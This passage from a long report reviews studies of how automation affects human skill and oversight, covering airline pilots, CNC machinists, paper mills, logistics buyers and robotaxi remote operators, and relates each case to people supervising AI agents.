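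The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from one of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on, and from five of 48 when they flew on basic instruments alone. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying that way.

Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route, and had the pilots navigate with radio beacons. All but one could still tune the equipment, but four did not set the final course printed on their chart, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were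 and what came next.

The third part of the study is the closest to oversight. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail in turn. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot said that something was wrong, but many pilots then handled the failure poorly. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, and seven failed to diagnose a faulty heading indicator, although a working one was available in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off between four and 13 times.

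Inattention can't explain most of this, because the pilots had noticed the problem. They may also have noticed it more easily than they would on a real flight, since people in a simulator expect trouble. The results suggest that oversight shouldn't be measured only by whether people spot errors. A developer might notice that an agent's code is behaving oddly but be unable to find the cause and fix it.

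Casner and colleagues did not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given the pilots the same tests earlier in their careers. They also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. But their results fit a 1971 experiment they describe, in which pilots trained and then stopped flying for four months. Those pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of a flight declined significantly.

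Two larger studies did compare pilots with different amounts of recent practice. Ebbatson had 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline fly a difficult approach by hand in a simulator, with uneven engine thrust. The number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month (none to ten) predicted how well they did, but their total flying hours (500 to 17,900) did not. Pilots with more recent practice held their airspeed more steadily (the correlation with variation in speed was -0.44, after allowing for total hours). Of the roughly 74 measures of performance Ebbatson tested, 12 were significantly related to recent practice, all in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about four.

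This doesn't prove that practice caused the difference. Pilots who fly well by hand may be more willing to turn the autopilot off, and Ebbatson acknowledges that pilots' attitudes may affect how often they fly by hand.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison in *Flying the Needles* (2016) depended less on such choices. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline's short-haul and long-haul fleets. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days and the long-haul pilots two or three. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in low cloud and gusty wind. The long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, even though the long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the short-haul first officers about 3,400.

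The fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A340 and the smaller A320, which could explain part of the difference. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this problem in *Stirring the Pot*, their reanalysis of the same flights. They argue that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, which makes the aircraft a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

These two studies seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying mostly intact. Much of the disagreement arises because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off an altitude, while the other studies measured small deviations. A rusty pilot can fly a less steady approach and still be safe, and none of Ebbatson's pilots had failed the licence check they took just before the experiment. But Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) found that airline pilots' basic instrument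 flying fell below the standard for their licence.

The studies make it likely that even people with long experience get somewhat worse at working unaided when they stop practising. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because only Casner and colleagues tested how pilots dealt with faults, and those were instrument faults rather than bad decisions by the automation.

### How much practice is supervision worth?

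Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their cognitive skills, while those who let it run lose them. This is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary because the study had only 16 pilots. A pilot who daydreams in the simulator may also have been distracted during the test, or may never have been very good at navigating.

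A simple model shows why it matters whether they are right. All the numbers in it are invented. Let S be a lawyer's skill at drafting, from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of contracts that the lawyer drafts by hand. Each month, drafting closes part of the gap between the lawyer's skill and 1, at a learning rate g. The contracts that the agent drafts give no practice, so skill decays at a rate d for that share of the work. The monthly change is:

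gp(1 − S) − d(1 − p)S

Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

S = gp / (gp + d(1 − p))

With g = 0.10 and d = 0.05, a lawyer's skill settles at 0.67 if they draft half of the contracts by hand and at 0.18 if they draft a tenth.

Skill declines gradually. If the lawyer goes from drafting half of the contracts to drafting a tenth, skill is still 0.59 after three months and falls to 0.43 after a year. A firm that checked after three months might conclude that there was little to worry about. Bainbridge's first generation of monitors also benefited from a slow decline, since they started with skills that took years to fade.

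How much skill a supervisor keeps depends heavily on how much practice supervising provides. If checking a draft gives 30 percent as much practice as writing one, a lawyer who drafts a tenth of the contracts and checks the rest gets as much practice as someone who drafts 37 percent (0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90). The lawyer's skill then settles at 0.54, compared with 0.18 if checking gives no practice. It would settle at 0.32 if checking gave 10 percent as much practice as drafting, and at 0.71 if it gave 50 percent, which is higher than for a lawyer who drafts half the contracts and learns nothing from checking the others.

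The decay rate also matters. If d were 0.01, the skill of the lawyer who drafts a tenth of the contracts would settle at 0.53 even if supervising had no practice value. Pilots' manual flying skills may decay about that slowly, since they needed little practice to stay at a safe level. But researchers have studied for decades how skills fade without use, and have studied the practice value of supervising much less, so the practice value is the quantity to measure.

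Watching a machine probably preserves skill better for some overseers than for others. Endsley and Kiris's finding suggests that it depends on whether they process the information actively. Airlines expect pilots to make their own rough calculation when the computer works out where to begin a descent, and a lawyer could list the clauses a contract needs before opening the agent's draft. Someone who just reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" gets much less practice. Bainbridge suspected that even good displays could cause problems, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it. An agent that explains its work very clearly may therefore make a draft easier to check but teach the reviewer less.

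To measure how much practice supervising provides, researchers could randomly assign lawyers to draft contracts, supervise an agent or do unrelated work for several months, and test their drafting before and after. If the drafters kept all their skill, those on unrelated work lost 20 points, and the supervisors lost 14, then supervising saved 6 of the 20 points, or about 30 percent as much skill as drafting did. Researchers could also use contracts with planted errors to test whether supervising preserved the ability to catch mistakes to the same degree. None of the pilot studies had groups like these.

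Such an experiment should include beginners, because the model assumes that supervising is as useful as practice for them as it is for experts. With a practice value of 30 percent, anyone who only supervises ends up at 0.46, whether they started as an expert or knew nothing. Bainbridge gives a reason to doubt this, since people build up this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Checking drafts may remind an experienced lawyer of things they once worked out for themselves, but it may do far less for someone who has never had to work them out.

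## What happened to factory workers when machines were automated?

Machinists learn their trade by making parts, much as lawyers learn theirs by drafting. From the 1950s onwards, many stopped guiding the cutting tool by hand and began tending a machine that followed a program. Their history is useful here because employers organised the work around similar machines in very different ways.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

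A machinist who works by hand uses cranks and levers to move the tool. With numerical control, a list of numbers controls the tool's movements instead. To drill forty holes in a steel plate, a programmer works out the position and depth of each hole, chooses the speed of the drill, and writes this as code, originally on punched tape. The machine's controller reads the code and drives motors that move the tool from hole to hole. An operator clamps the plate, starts the program and watches the machine run.

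Engineers at MIT built the first numerically controlled machine tool in the early 1950s under a contract with the US Air Force. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) recount in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that it made helicopter parts that needed more precision than even skilled machinists could easily achieve. In the mid-1970s manufacturers put microprocessors into the controllers, and the technology became computer numerical control, or CNC.

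General Electric had already tried another method, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them from the tape. GE's engineers demonstrated the method in 1947 and could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The recording included even the small adjustments that machinists make without thinking, such as allowing for a worn tool. The method needed no computer or programmer, so it would have suited small workshops.

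Numerical control won, and the historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that the reasons were largely political. Managers preferred it, he wrote, because it gave them control of production, while record-playback would have left that control with skilled workers. General Electric had reason to care who held control. In January 1946 a strike closed all its plants, and in March the company gave in and raised wages. Lemuel Boulware, its new vice president, reportedly told managers that employees had come to think they were "in the driver's seat" and that this must never happen again. The company began its automation project during the years of conflict that followed.

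Noble's own evidence points to other reasons as well. People who saw record-playback demonstrated complained that it copied any error in the pattern used to guide the tool, and that it added the machine's inaccuracy during recording and again during replay. The Air Force and the aircraft industry wanted extreme accuracy at the time. Record-playback's inventors also recommended it chiefly because it reduced the skill needed for production. One manager called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a firm could record its best machinist once and hire cheaper people to run the tape. An employer who only wanted to save on skilled labour could therefore have chosen either method, although with numerical control the firm didn't need the outstanding machinist even to make the first part.

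Automation let people who had never cut metal decide how it should be cut. For *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, Martin and Beach (1992) interviewed and tested 45 people who worked in American machining, including seven engineers. All seven engineers had written at least 50 programs for CNC machines, but five had never made a part on one. Most of the seven came from a single source, so they may not be typical, but they show that such programmers existed.

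### Who writes the program?

Numerical control lets employers take planning away from machinists but doesn't force them to. B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, made this point against Noble in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner claimed that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops, which are mostly tiny firms that make parts to order. In those shops, Kuttner wrote, machinists still planned the work but had better tools, and the new technology never succeeded without an experienced machinist in control.

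The journalist James Fallows, whose review of Noble's book had prompted the letter, replied with a 1983 inventory showing that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines. Kuttner was therefore wrong about where most of the machines were, but could still have been right about what happened in small shops.

The evidence from small shops is mixed. Researchers from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, visited seven in New England for *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984). The owners had generally moved planning off the shop floor, and all said they could now run their machines with less skilled people. One recalled spending "half my life on my hands and knees", begging skilled workers to stay. But in some shops, machinists had begun to edit programs at the machine or take turns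 in the programming office.

One-day visits to seven shops can't show what was typical. The management researcher Maryellen Kelley (1990) used a much better sample in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*. Her data came from a national survey, in 1986 and 1987, of production managers at randomly chosen plants of different sizes in 21 industries. Manual workers had the best chance to take on programming in small plants that belonged to small firms, which supports Kuttner. The technology and the product market did not by themselves determine who did the programming. Managers reported who did which tasks, but the survey did not test anyone's knowledge.

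Many plants fell between the two extremes. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (1989), Kelley found that office staff and manual workers often shared control of the machines. In an earlier review of case studies from several countries, Kelley (1986) found no general pattern of deskilling and little evidence of general upgrading. The effect on skills depended on factors such as labour relations, unexpected technical problems, and how the firm had organised the work before the machine arrived.

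The machine's design also affected who wrote the programs. With the early machines, someone usually prepared the tape away from the shop floor. A CNC machine has its own computer, so a machinist can write or change the program at the machine. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch* gives an estimate that machinists write the programs this way in 60 percent of shops with CNC machines. Programming at the machine makes sense when a shop makes only a few copies of each part, because the machinist would otherwise spend much of the day waiting for the office to send programs.

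### Two jobs at the same machine

A machinist who writes the programs for an automated machine studies the drawing, decides which cut to make first, watches the result, and changes the program if the tool chatters. An operator who receives the programs loads the metal and watches. Both supervise the same machine, but the machinist still practises most of the trade. If Bainbridge was right that people build up this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, the machinist should keep far more of it than the operator.

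Martin and Beach offer limited support from an earlier case study, in which they observed an expert and a novice machinist who both wrote programs. They concluded that once a machinist had mastered the code, questions about machining again took precedence over questions about programming. But the study had only two subjects, and nobody seems to have tested the same machinists before and after years of either job.

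OTA's researchers studied a large aircraft manufacturer where programmers made most of the decisions, though operators still controlled the cutting speed and how fast the metal moved past the tool. The researchers concluded that the operators' job still took skill, but in the form of "alert supervision". They also found that operators had trouble staying involved in the cutting and complained of boredom. Many felt they didn't understand their machines well enough to get the best out of them. One compared the situation to putting the pilot of a DC-3, a 1930s propeller aircraft, in a 747.

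This resembles the job of someone who approves an agent's work all day without choosing its method. The operators' complaints also suggest that supervision requires both domain competence and skill in operating the automation. The operators were short of both because they had lost practice in the old trade and hadn't received enough training on the new machine.

Most of the managers and machinists OTA interviewed in the small shops thought people should train on hand-operated machines before using numerically controlled ones. The people Martin and Beach interviewed largely agreed, and would not recommend a future workforce without traditional practical knowledge. These opinions come from people who had learned that way themselves, and people tend to value their own training. But the owners in OTA's study also said they were pleased to need fewer skilled workers, so they had no obvious reason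 to exaggerate the value of the old skills.

Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, traced 57 machining jobs in American machinery manufacturing over 30 years as numerical control spread. Average skill fell by 1 percent on one measure and did not change significantly on another. These results give little support to either Braverman's followers or the people who expected a general rise in skill.

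An average can hide large changes in particular shops and jobs, though. Boustan and colleagues cite the same article as evidence that shops with CNC replaced skilled machinists with unskilled machine tenders. That can happen in some shops while the industry's average hardly changes, if few machinists are replaced or other jobs gain skill. The average would also be near zero if shops like OTA's and shops like Kuttner's roughly cancelled each other out. For a worker in one of those jobs, the employer's decision about who programs the machine would matter much more than the average.

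A little evidence suggests that the decision mattered to employers too. In north-east England, Chiles (1986) found that small subcontractors with highly skilled shop-floor workers had survived hard times, while companies that used numerical control to deskill the shop floor had shrunk dramatically. This does not show that deskilling caused the decline, because a company that is already losing orders has a strong reason to look for cheaper labour.

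### From the vat to the screen

Machinists could still see the metal and hear the tool, but automation in pulp and paper mills moved many operators away from the material. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff spent years in such mills researching her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had once walked among the vats and rollers and judged the pulp by its feel and smell. After the mills installed computers, they sat in a control room and read numbers on a screen.

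Zuboff used "automate" to mean having a machine do what people's bodies did, with more control and less reliance on their skill, and "informate" to mean using the information that the machine produces in the process. A sensor that lets a computer adjust the temperature of a vat also records that temperature, and an operator can use the record to learn why some batches turn out badly. This happens only if managers let operators see the data, teach them what it means and allow them to act on it. Zuboff found that many managers were reluctant to do so because their authority rested partly on knowing things that operators did not.

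The operators lost a direct way of knowing what was happening, and with it some of their confidence. Suppose the screen shows a chemical's level falling. The pulp may be using more of it, a valve may have closed, or the sensor may be dirty. An operator who knows the vat can go and look, but one who knows only the screen has to work out which other readings each explanation would change, and then check them. Zuboff called the ability to reason this way "intellective skill". It requires understanding the whole process in a way that operators had not needed to when they could put a hand in the pulp.

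So the new job could demand more thought than the old one. Lewis (1996), in *Studying the Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs*, places Zuboff among the writers who expect technology to raise skill. That fairly describes what she hoped for, but in her account of the mills, workers didn't automatically gain the new understanding when the screens arrived. Her evidence comes from interviews and observation. Lewis says Zuboff recognised a weakness in these methods, which is that workers often think there is "nothing to" the things they do every day, so they may not mention a skill they are about to lose.

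*Deskilling or enskilling?* (1985), a study of three British paper mills, also disputed Braverman, proposing a "compensatory" theory in which technical change removes skill from some jobs and adds it to others. OTA found this pattern in large American factories, where operators' jobs often became duller and maintenance jobs became harder. An electrician at a farm equipment maker called the new technology "scary as hell" but loved it.

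The electrician could find out why the system had stopped, but the operators nearby often could not. A factory can therefore still deal with faults after the people watching the machines lose the ability to do so, provided that an expert is close enough to arrive in time. A firm that uses agents could similarly keep a few experts on call for many overseers, but the overseers would have to know enough to tell when to call one. Operators can see that a machine has stopped, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task will often carry on and deliver a finished product.

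### What happened to jobs and wages

Boustan and colleagues tried to measure how CNC machines affected American industry between the late 1960s and 2007. They couldn't just compare firms that bought the machines with firms that didn't, because the buyers may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

Instead they used a list of the tools that each metalworking industry owned in 1958, before the technology spread, and tracked how quickly makers in Japan, Germany and Italy switched each type of tool to computer control. Aircraft manufacturers relied on boring and milling machines, which switched early, while carmakers relied more on gear-cutting machines, which switched late. An industry's "exposure" in a given year is the share of its 1958 tools, by value, predicted to be computerised by then, based on how quickly each type switched in those three countries. By 1990 the aircraft industry's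 exposure was about 10 percentage points higher than the car industry's. The table shows the outcomes associated with a difference of that size.

| Outcome in the industry | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up 9 percent |
| Production workers | down 11 percent |
| All workers | down 6 percent, not statistically significant |
| Workers with a high-school education or less | down 14 to 21 percent |
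| College graduates | up 19 percent |
| Non-union workers | down 15 percent |
| Union members | no clear change |

These results come from the paper's June 2024 revision. The 2022 version found job gains among union members, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*, but the revision no longer does. Some of the other results are also fragile because the study divides metalworking into only seven industries. The increase in college graduates disappears if one leaves out precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry. The rise in productivity and the fall in production jobs hold in all the checks.

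Places with more exposed industries lost jobs in metalworking, but total employment there hardly changed, because jobs in other manufacturing and in trade made up for the loss. Some workers went back to school. Among men who worked in metal manufacturing and had no degree, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the share enrolled in higher education, which averaged around 5 percent.

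This is fairly good news for workers, but it is limited evidence about expertise because Boustan and colleagues counted jobs and diplomas. A factory that replaces two machinists with a graduate who programs the machines may lose the only people who could tell by the sound that a tool was about to break.

*Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* (Kunst, 2019) uses wages to study skill. It compares craft workers, who understand most stages of making a product, with other production workers such as machine operators. In the 1950s craft workers in 86 countries earned a premium of about 37 percentage points over the others. By the 2000s the premium had shrunk to about 9 points. Across 44 countries with employment data, the average number of craft workers for each other production worker fell from 4.9 in the first year available (typically around 1974) to 1.4 in the last (around 2009).

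A loom fixer may understand looms as well as ever and still earn less because mills need fewer loom fixers, so a falling wage doesn't prove a loss of expertise. But Kunst also found that other production workers' wages had not risen relative to wages outside manufacturing, which suggests that these workers did not pick up the skills that the craft workers had supplied. Any new skilled work seems to have gone to white-collar staff. This fits Boustan and colleagues' results, and it supports Braverman's theory more than the averages in the previous debate did, because those averages combined machine operators with engineers.

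The shrinking premium also matters for oversight, because fewer young people will spend years learning a craft that no longer pays.

Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw (2007) found a more hopeful result in valve factories. They compared plants that had adopted new computerised equipment with plants that had not. As Boustan and colleagues summarise the findings, plants that adopted CNC needed less machine time to make a part and asked for more skill from the machine operators they hired. A change in the mix of jobs can't explain this rise in skill, because it occurred within a single occupation. But the finding concerns what employers looked for in new operators, not whether existing operators had kept or lost their knowledge.

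The findings on valve makers and craft workers can both be true, because the same factory could employ fewer all-round machinists, pay them a smaller premium, and expect more of the operators who remain. None of these studies measured how well people caught a machine's errors, which would be the closest equivalent to how well people oversee AI agents.

### How far agents resemble machine tools

The factory lesson that applies most clearly to AI agents is that employers can choose how to divide the work. A law firm can have one person write the instructions for its agents and ten others approve the drafts, as the aircraft manufacturer did with its programs. Or each lawyer can plan a contract, direct the agent and revise the result, like a machinist in a job shop. Even if both firms used the same agent, their lawyers would probably know very different amounts about contracts after five years.

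Machined parts were much easier to check than contracts drafted by an AI agent. A drawing specifies a hole's width and the acceptable error, and an inspector with a gauge can tell in seconds whether the part is good, without knowing how to program the machine or cut metal. Someone reviewing a liability clause has no such standard or instrument and has to judge what would suit the client and whether the clause provides it. A decline in domain competence could therefore impair contract review more than parts inspection.

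A machine tool also repeats itself. If a program drills 500 plates, an inspector might measure the first one and then every fiftieth in case the drill wears down. Those eleven measurements are good evidence about all 500 because the same program drills each plate. An agent chooses its own steps each time, so the quality of one contract is much weaker evidence about the next. If a reviewer picks eleven of 500 contracts at random and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 24 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

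Firms can avoid part of this problem by having an agent write a program instead of doing the job itself. An agent that calculates the pay of 500 employees one at a time might make a different mistake for each. If it writes a payroll program instead, a person can inspect and test the program once and then run it every month, much like a tape on a machine tool. This method suits work that follows fixed rules, which describes little of what lawyers do.

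Factory automation also differs from agent supervision in where the knowledge ends up. When employers took planning away from machinists, they gave it to programmers, so someone at the firm still knew why the tool moved as it did. Even record-playback began with a person who could make the part. When an overseer approves an agent's plan without understanding it, the firm may have nobody who can explain the choice or make it again without the agent.

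Zuboff's idea of informating suggests that overseers could learn from the agents they supervise. An agent can record which files it opened, which precedents it compared and where it changed its plan, and a lawyer could learn from this record as a mill operator learned from temperature readings. But when an agent summarizes its own work, a mistaken assumption in the draft is likely to appear in the summary too, whereas a thermometer measures the vat independently of the computer that controls it. A log of the agent's actions kept by other software is more independent than the agent's summary, but reading it takes more knowledge of the work.

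## What happened to skill in warehouses, planning and road transport?

Logistics companies log nearly everything they store and move, and software uses the logs to make many of their decisions. People work with this software in three roles. Warehouse pickers and truck drivers follow its instructions or work under its surveillance. Planners, buyers and dispatchers review its decisions and can sometimes overrule them. Remote operators help driverless vehicles when the driving software can't resolve a situation. The work of planners and remote operators resembles overseeing an AI agent. Pickers and drivers don't do that kind of work, but their experience shows where a firm's knowledge can go when software takes over the planning.

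### Who knows where things are

In an old-fashioned storeroom, an experienced worker knows where the goods are, and a newcomer has to ask. If software tracks a barcode on every item, it can direct the newcomer to the right shelf, and the firm no longer depends on the experienced worker's memory. *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism* (Delfanti, 2021) uses interviews with Amazon's warehouse workers and managers to describe this kind of work, in which algorithms assign tasks and monitor workers. It is a form of what Edwards called technical control, with software in place of the assembly line.

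Gutelius and Theodore (2019), in *The Future of Warehouse Work*, expected such changes to spread through American warehouses. They thought mass job losses were less likely than worse jobs, with monotonous tasks, closer surveillance and less need for skill. Their forecast covered the next five to ten years and drew on industry research and interviews. According to a follow-up, *Pandemic-Related Trends in Warehouse Technology Adoption*, warehouse operators invested only modestly in new technology during the pandemic, and short contracts and low profits discouraged firms that run warehouses for others from investing.

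Truck drivers lost control over their work more than they lost skill. Levy (2015) explains in *The Contexts of Control* that fleet management systems record drivers' locations and activities and send the data to a dispatcher, who can use it to measure their performance. American regulations now require digital monitors in trucks to stop drivers from working while exhausted, and Levy describes in *Data Driven* how companies use the same devices for further surveillance. Reversing a trailer into a loading bay takes as much skill as before, but drivers have less freedom to organize their own day.

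Dispatchers receive data about drivers but don't acquire all of their knowledge. A dispatcher can see on a screen that a truck has stopped on a mountain road, but the driver knows whether the road is too icy to continue. Neither Delfanti nor Levy tested anyone's skill, so their work is better evidence about who holds information and power than about what skills workers have lost.

### When overriding the software helps

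A buyer who reviews an algorithm's decisions is closer to a lawyer who reviews an agent's drafts. Researchers can measure how good the buyer's corrections are if a company applies them in some places and ignores them in others.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a field experiment at an American retailer of car parts. The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. Its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides for more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in other, randomly selected stores.

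The stores that followed the buyers' overrides were 5.77 percent less profitable. But for parts that were new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. The buyers did worse overall because most parts were not new.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) gives the researchers' explanation for the buyers' good overrides. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but its supplier already knows something about demand, because car dealers order replacements from manufacturers while the cars are under warranty. Buyers can ask the supplier, and the researchers learned in interviews that they do so all the time. The experiment did not compare buyers with and without good contacts, or veterans with beginners, so it can't confirm that contacts or experience produced the good overrides.

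If the explanation is right, the buyers were useful because they had information the tool lacked, not because they forecast better. They also needed to recognise when they had no such advantage, and apparently they often didn't, since the tool's choices did better than their overrides on older parts. If new parts bring in a tenth of the retailer's profit, overrides on those parts would add about 2.3 percent to total profit, and overrides on all other parts would have to reduce it by about 8 percent to produce the overall loss. The retailer could then turn a loss of nearly 6 percent into a small gain by allowing overrides only on new parts, with no extra training for its buyers.

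This kind of advantage may not last, because an AI agent with an email account could also ask suppliers about demand, which the retailer's tool could not do. A buyer who stops talking to suppliers because the agent does it would lose the advantage even if their skills stayed the same.

Software can also help decide which human corrections to accept. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a pricing experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which an algorithm predicted which of the managers' price changes would do worst. Blocking changes from that group improved results on average. The company only risked blocking the least promising changes, so the experiment doesn't show that managers' changes do harm in general.

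Workers sometimes override software because its instructions are awkward to follow. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which made packing slower. Sometimes the packers had information the algorithm lacked, such as that a coat won't fold as flat as its listed size suggests. At other times they couldn't or wouldn't carry out a complicated arrangement exactly.

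Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicts when a packer is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instructions in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the packages the new version targeted, packers switched boxes 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent under the old version, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The experiment shows that a firm can learn from overrides, including those that slow the work down. Because it compared two algorithms, it doesn't show whether experienced packers make better overrides either.

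A firm that forbids overrides gives up that source of information. According to *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, in the newsletter Shopifreaks, some Amazon managers have been bypassing a staffing algorithm because, they say, it recommends cutting staff after a brief slowdown in packages. Amazon plans to enforce the algorithm's use. The managers may be right, but the car-parts buyers also trusted their own judgement and were mostly wrong. Amazon could test whether the managers are right by following them in some warehouses and the algorithm in others.

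### Forty vehicles to one operator

A driverless taxi, much like an AI agent, chooses its own steps towards a goal and sometimes requests help from a person. If a police officer is turning traffic away from a closed road, for example, the taxi sends images of the scene to a remote operator, who suggests another route. The driving software then plans the manoeuvre and carries it out if it judges it safe. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) found that automating taxis redistributes tasks among many jobs in this way, rather than only removing the driver's job.

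In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote operators. All seven replies, including Aurora (2026), describe similar jobs, though Tesla also lets operators drive a stuck vehicle slowly as a last resort. Wong interviewed operators at Pony.ai in China for *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. The table compares six of these eight companies.

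| Company | What operators can do | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Certification for each type of request; all operators recertify every six months |
| Tesla | Suggest or change the path; drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, random audits |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | About 60 days, including practice on a closed course |
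| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | Several days of basic training, then simulations and supervised practice on roads |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments |
| Pony.ai | Give guidance and help passengers | About a month of training, then about six months with an experienced colleague |

Waymo reported about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. Wong cites a much lower Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035. The two figures may count different things, since Waymo's counts only operators on duty. Filling 70 seats day and night takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, which brings Waymo's ratio down to about ten vehicles per employee. Chinese regulators long required about one operator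 for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often the operators intervene. An anonymous former Waymo operator, whom Markey's office cited in its letter to the companies, reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day in 2021. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen since then, and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an operator answers. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now.

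As vehicles improve, they need help less often, but companies can keep operators in practice by giving each of them more vehicles. If every vehicle needs help a quarter as often and every operator covers four times as many, each operator answers as many requests as before. A law firm whose agent rarely makes a mistake could likewise keep its reviewers in practice by having fewer of them.

Having fewer overseers is risky when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The vehicles can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from an operator first. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that requests came in faster than operators could answer them, and that the delays added to congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation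 authority, at least three vehicles obstructed emergency services and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

The queue would have grown even if the operators had been excellent. Ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute on an ordinary day, the operators are idle most of the time. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, 600 vehicles are waiting after half an hour. A firm with one reviewer for forty AI agents could face the same problem when a new law makes all its standard contracts out of date. Zoox told the senator that it can add staff or take robotaxis out of service when its operators get too busy, and a firm could likewise pause some of its agents.

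### Waiting for the vehicle to ask

Waymo's operators don't watch the vehicles between requests, so they start each case without knowing what has just happened, but the vehicle remains in control and can usually stop while they look. This arrangement avoids the long, dull watch that Bainbridge worried about. However, if the software makes a mistake and doesn't register any doubt, it sends no request and the operator can't correct the mistake. Someone who reviews an agent's work only when the agent asks for approval will miss the same kind of mistake.

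Operators can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an operator gave the vehicle incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office wondered whether the operator held an American driving licence or had seen an outdated image. The lack of a licence would raise doubts about the operator's knowledge of the rules, whereas an outdated image would have misled even an expert.

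Most of the domain competence remote operators need is an understanding of roads and traffic, which many presumably maintain by driving outside work. This is unusual. Lawyers who stop drafting contracts at work, for example, rarely draft them in their spare time. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines. They need a local licence and receive training in American road rules, but driving there gives them less practice in those rules.

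Operators may also learn less from this work than one would expect from the number of requests they handle. People learn by seeing the results of what they do, but a Waymo operator returns to the queue after a few seconds, perhaps before the vehicle has finished its manoeuvre. Team leaders make up for some of this by going over a sample of cases in monthly coaching sessions. At Pony.ai, the vehicles now get around most obstacles without help, so operators get fewer chances to judge a difficult road. They spend more of their time on passengers and are getting better at customer service. One told Wong about reminding people to fasten their seat belts and calming a rider frightened by a normal U-turn.

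The people doing the job now may also know more than their successors will. One of Pony.ai's team leaders had been a driving instructor and spent more than a year as a safety operator inside the cars, and Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers as remote operators. Later recruits may never have sat in a test vehicle as it made mistakes.

No study seems to have followed the skill of remote operators, or of planners and buyers who supervise software, over time. The override experiments measured profit, prices or packing time, not what people knew at the start and end. The companies' letters list training requirements but include no test results, so they can't show whether operators' skill improves or declines.

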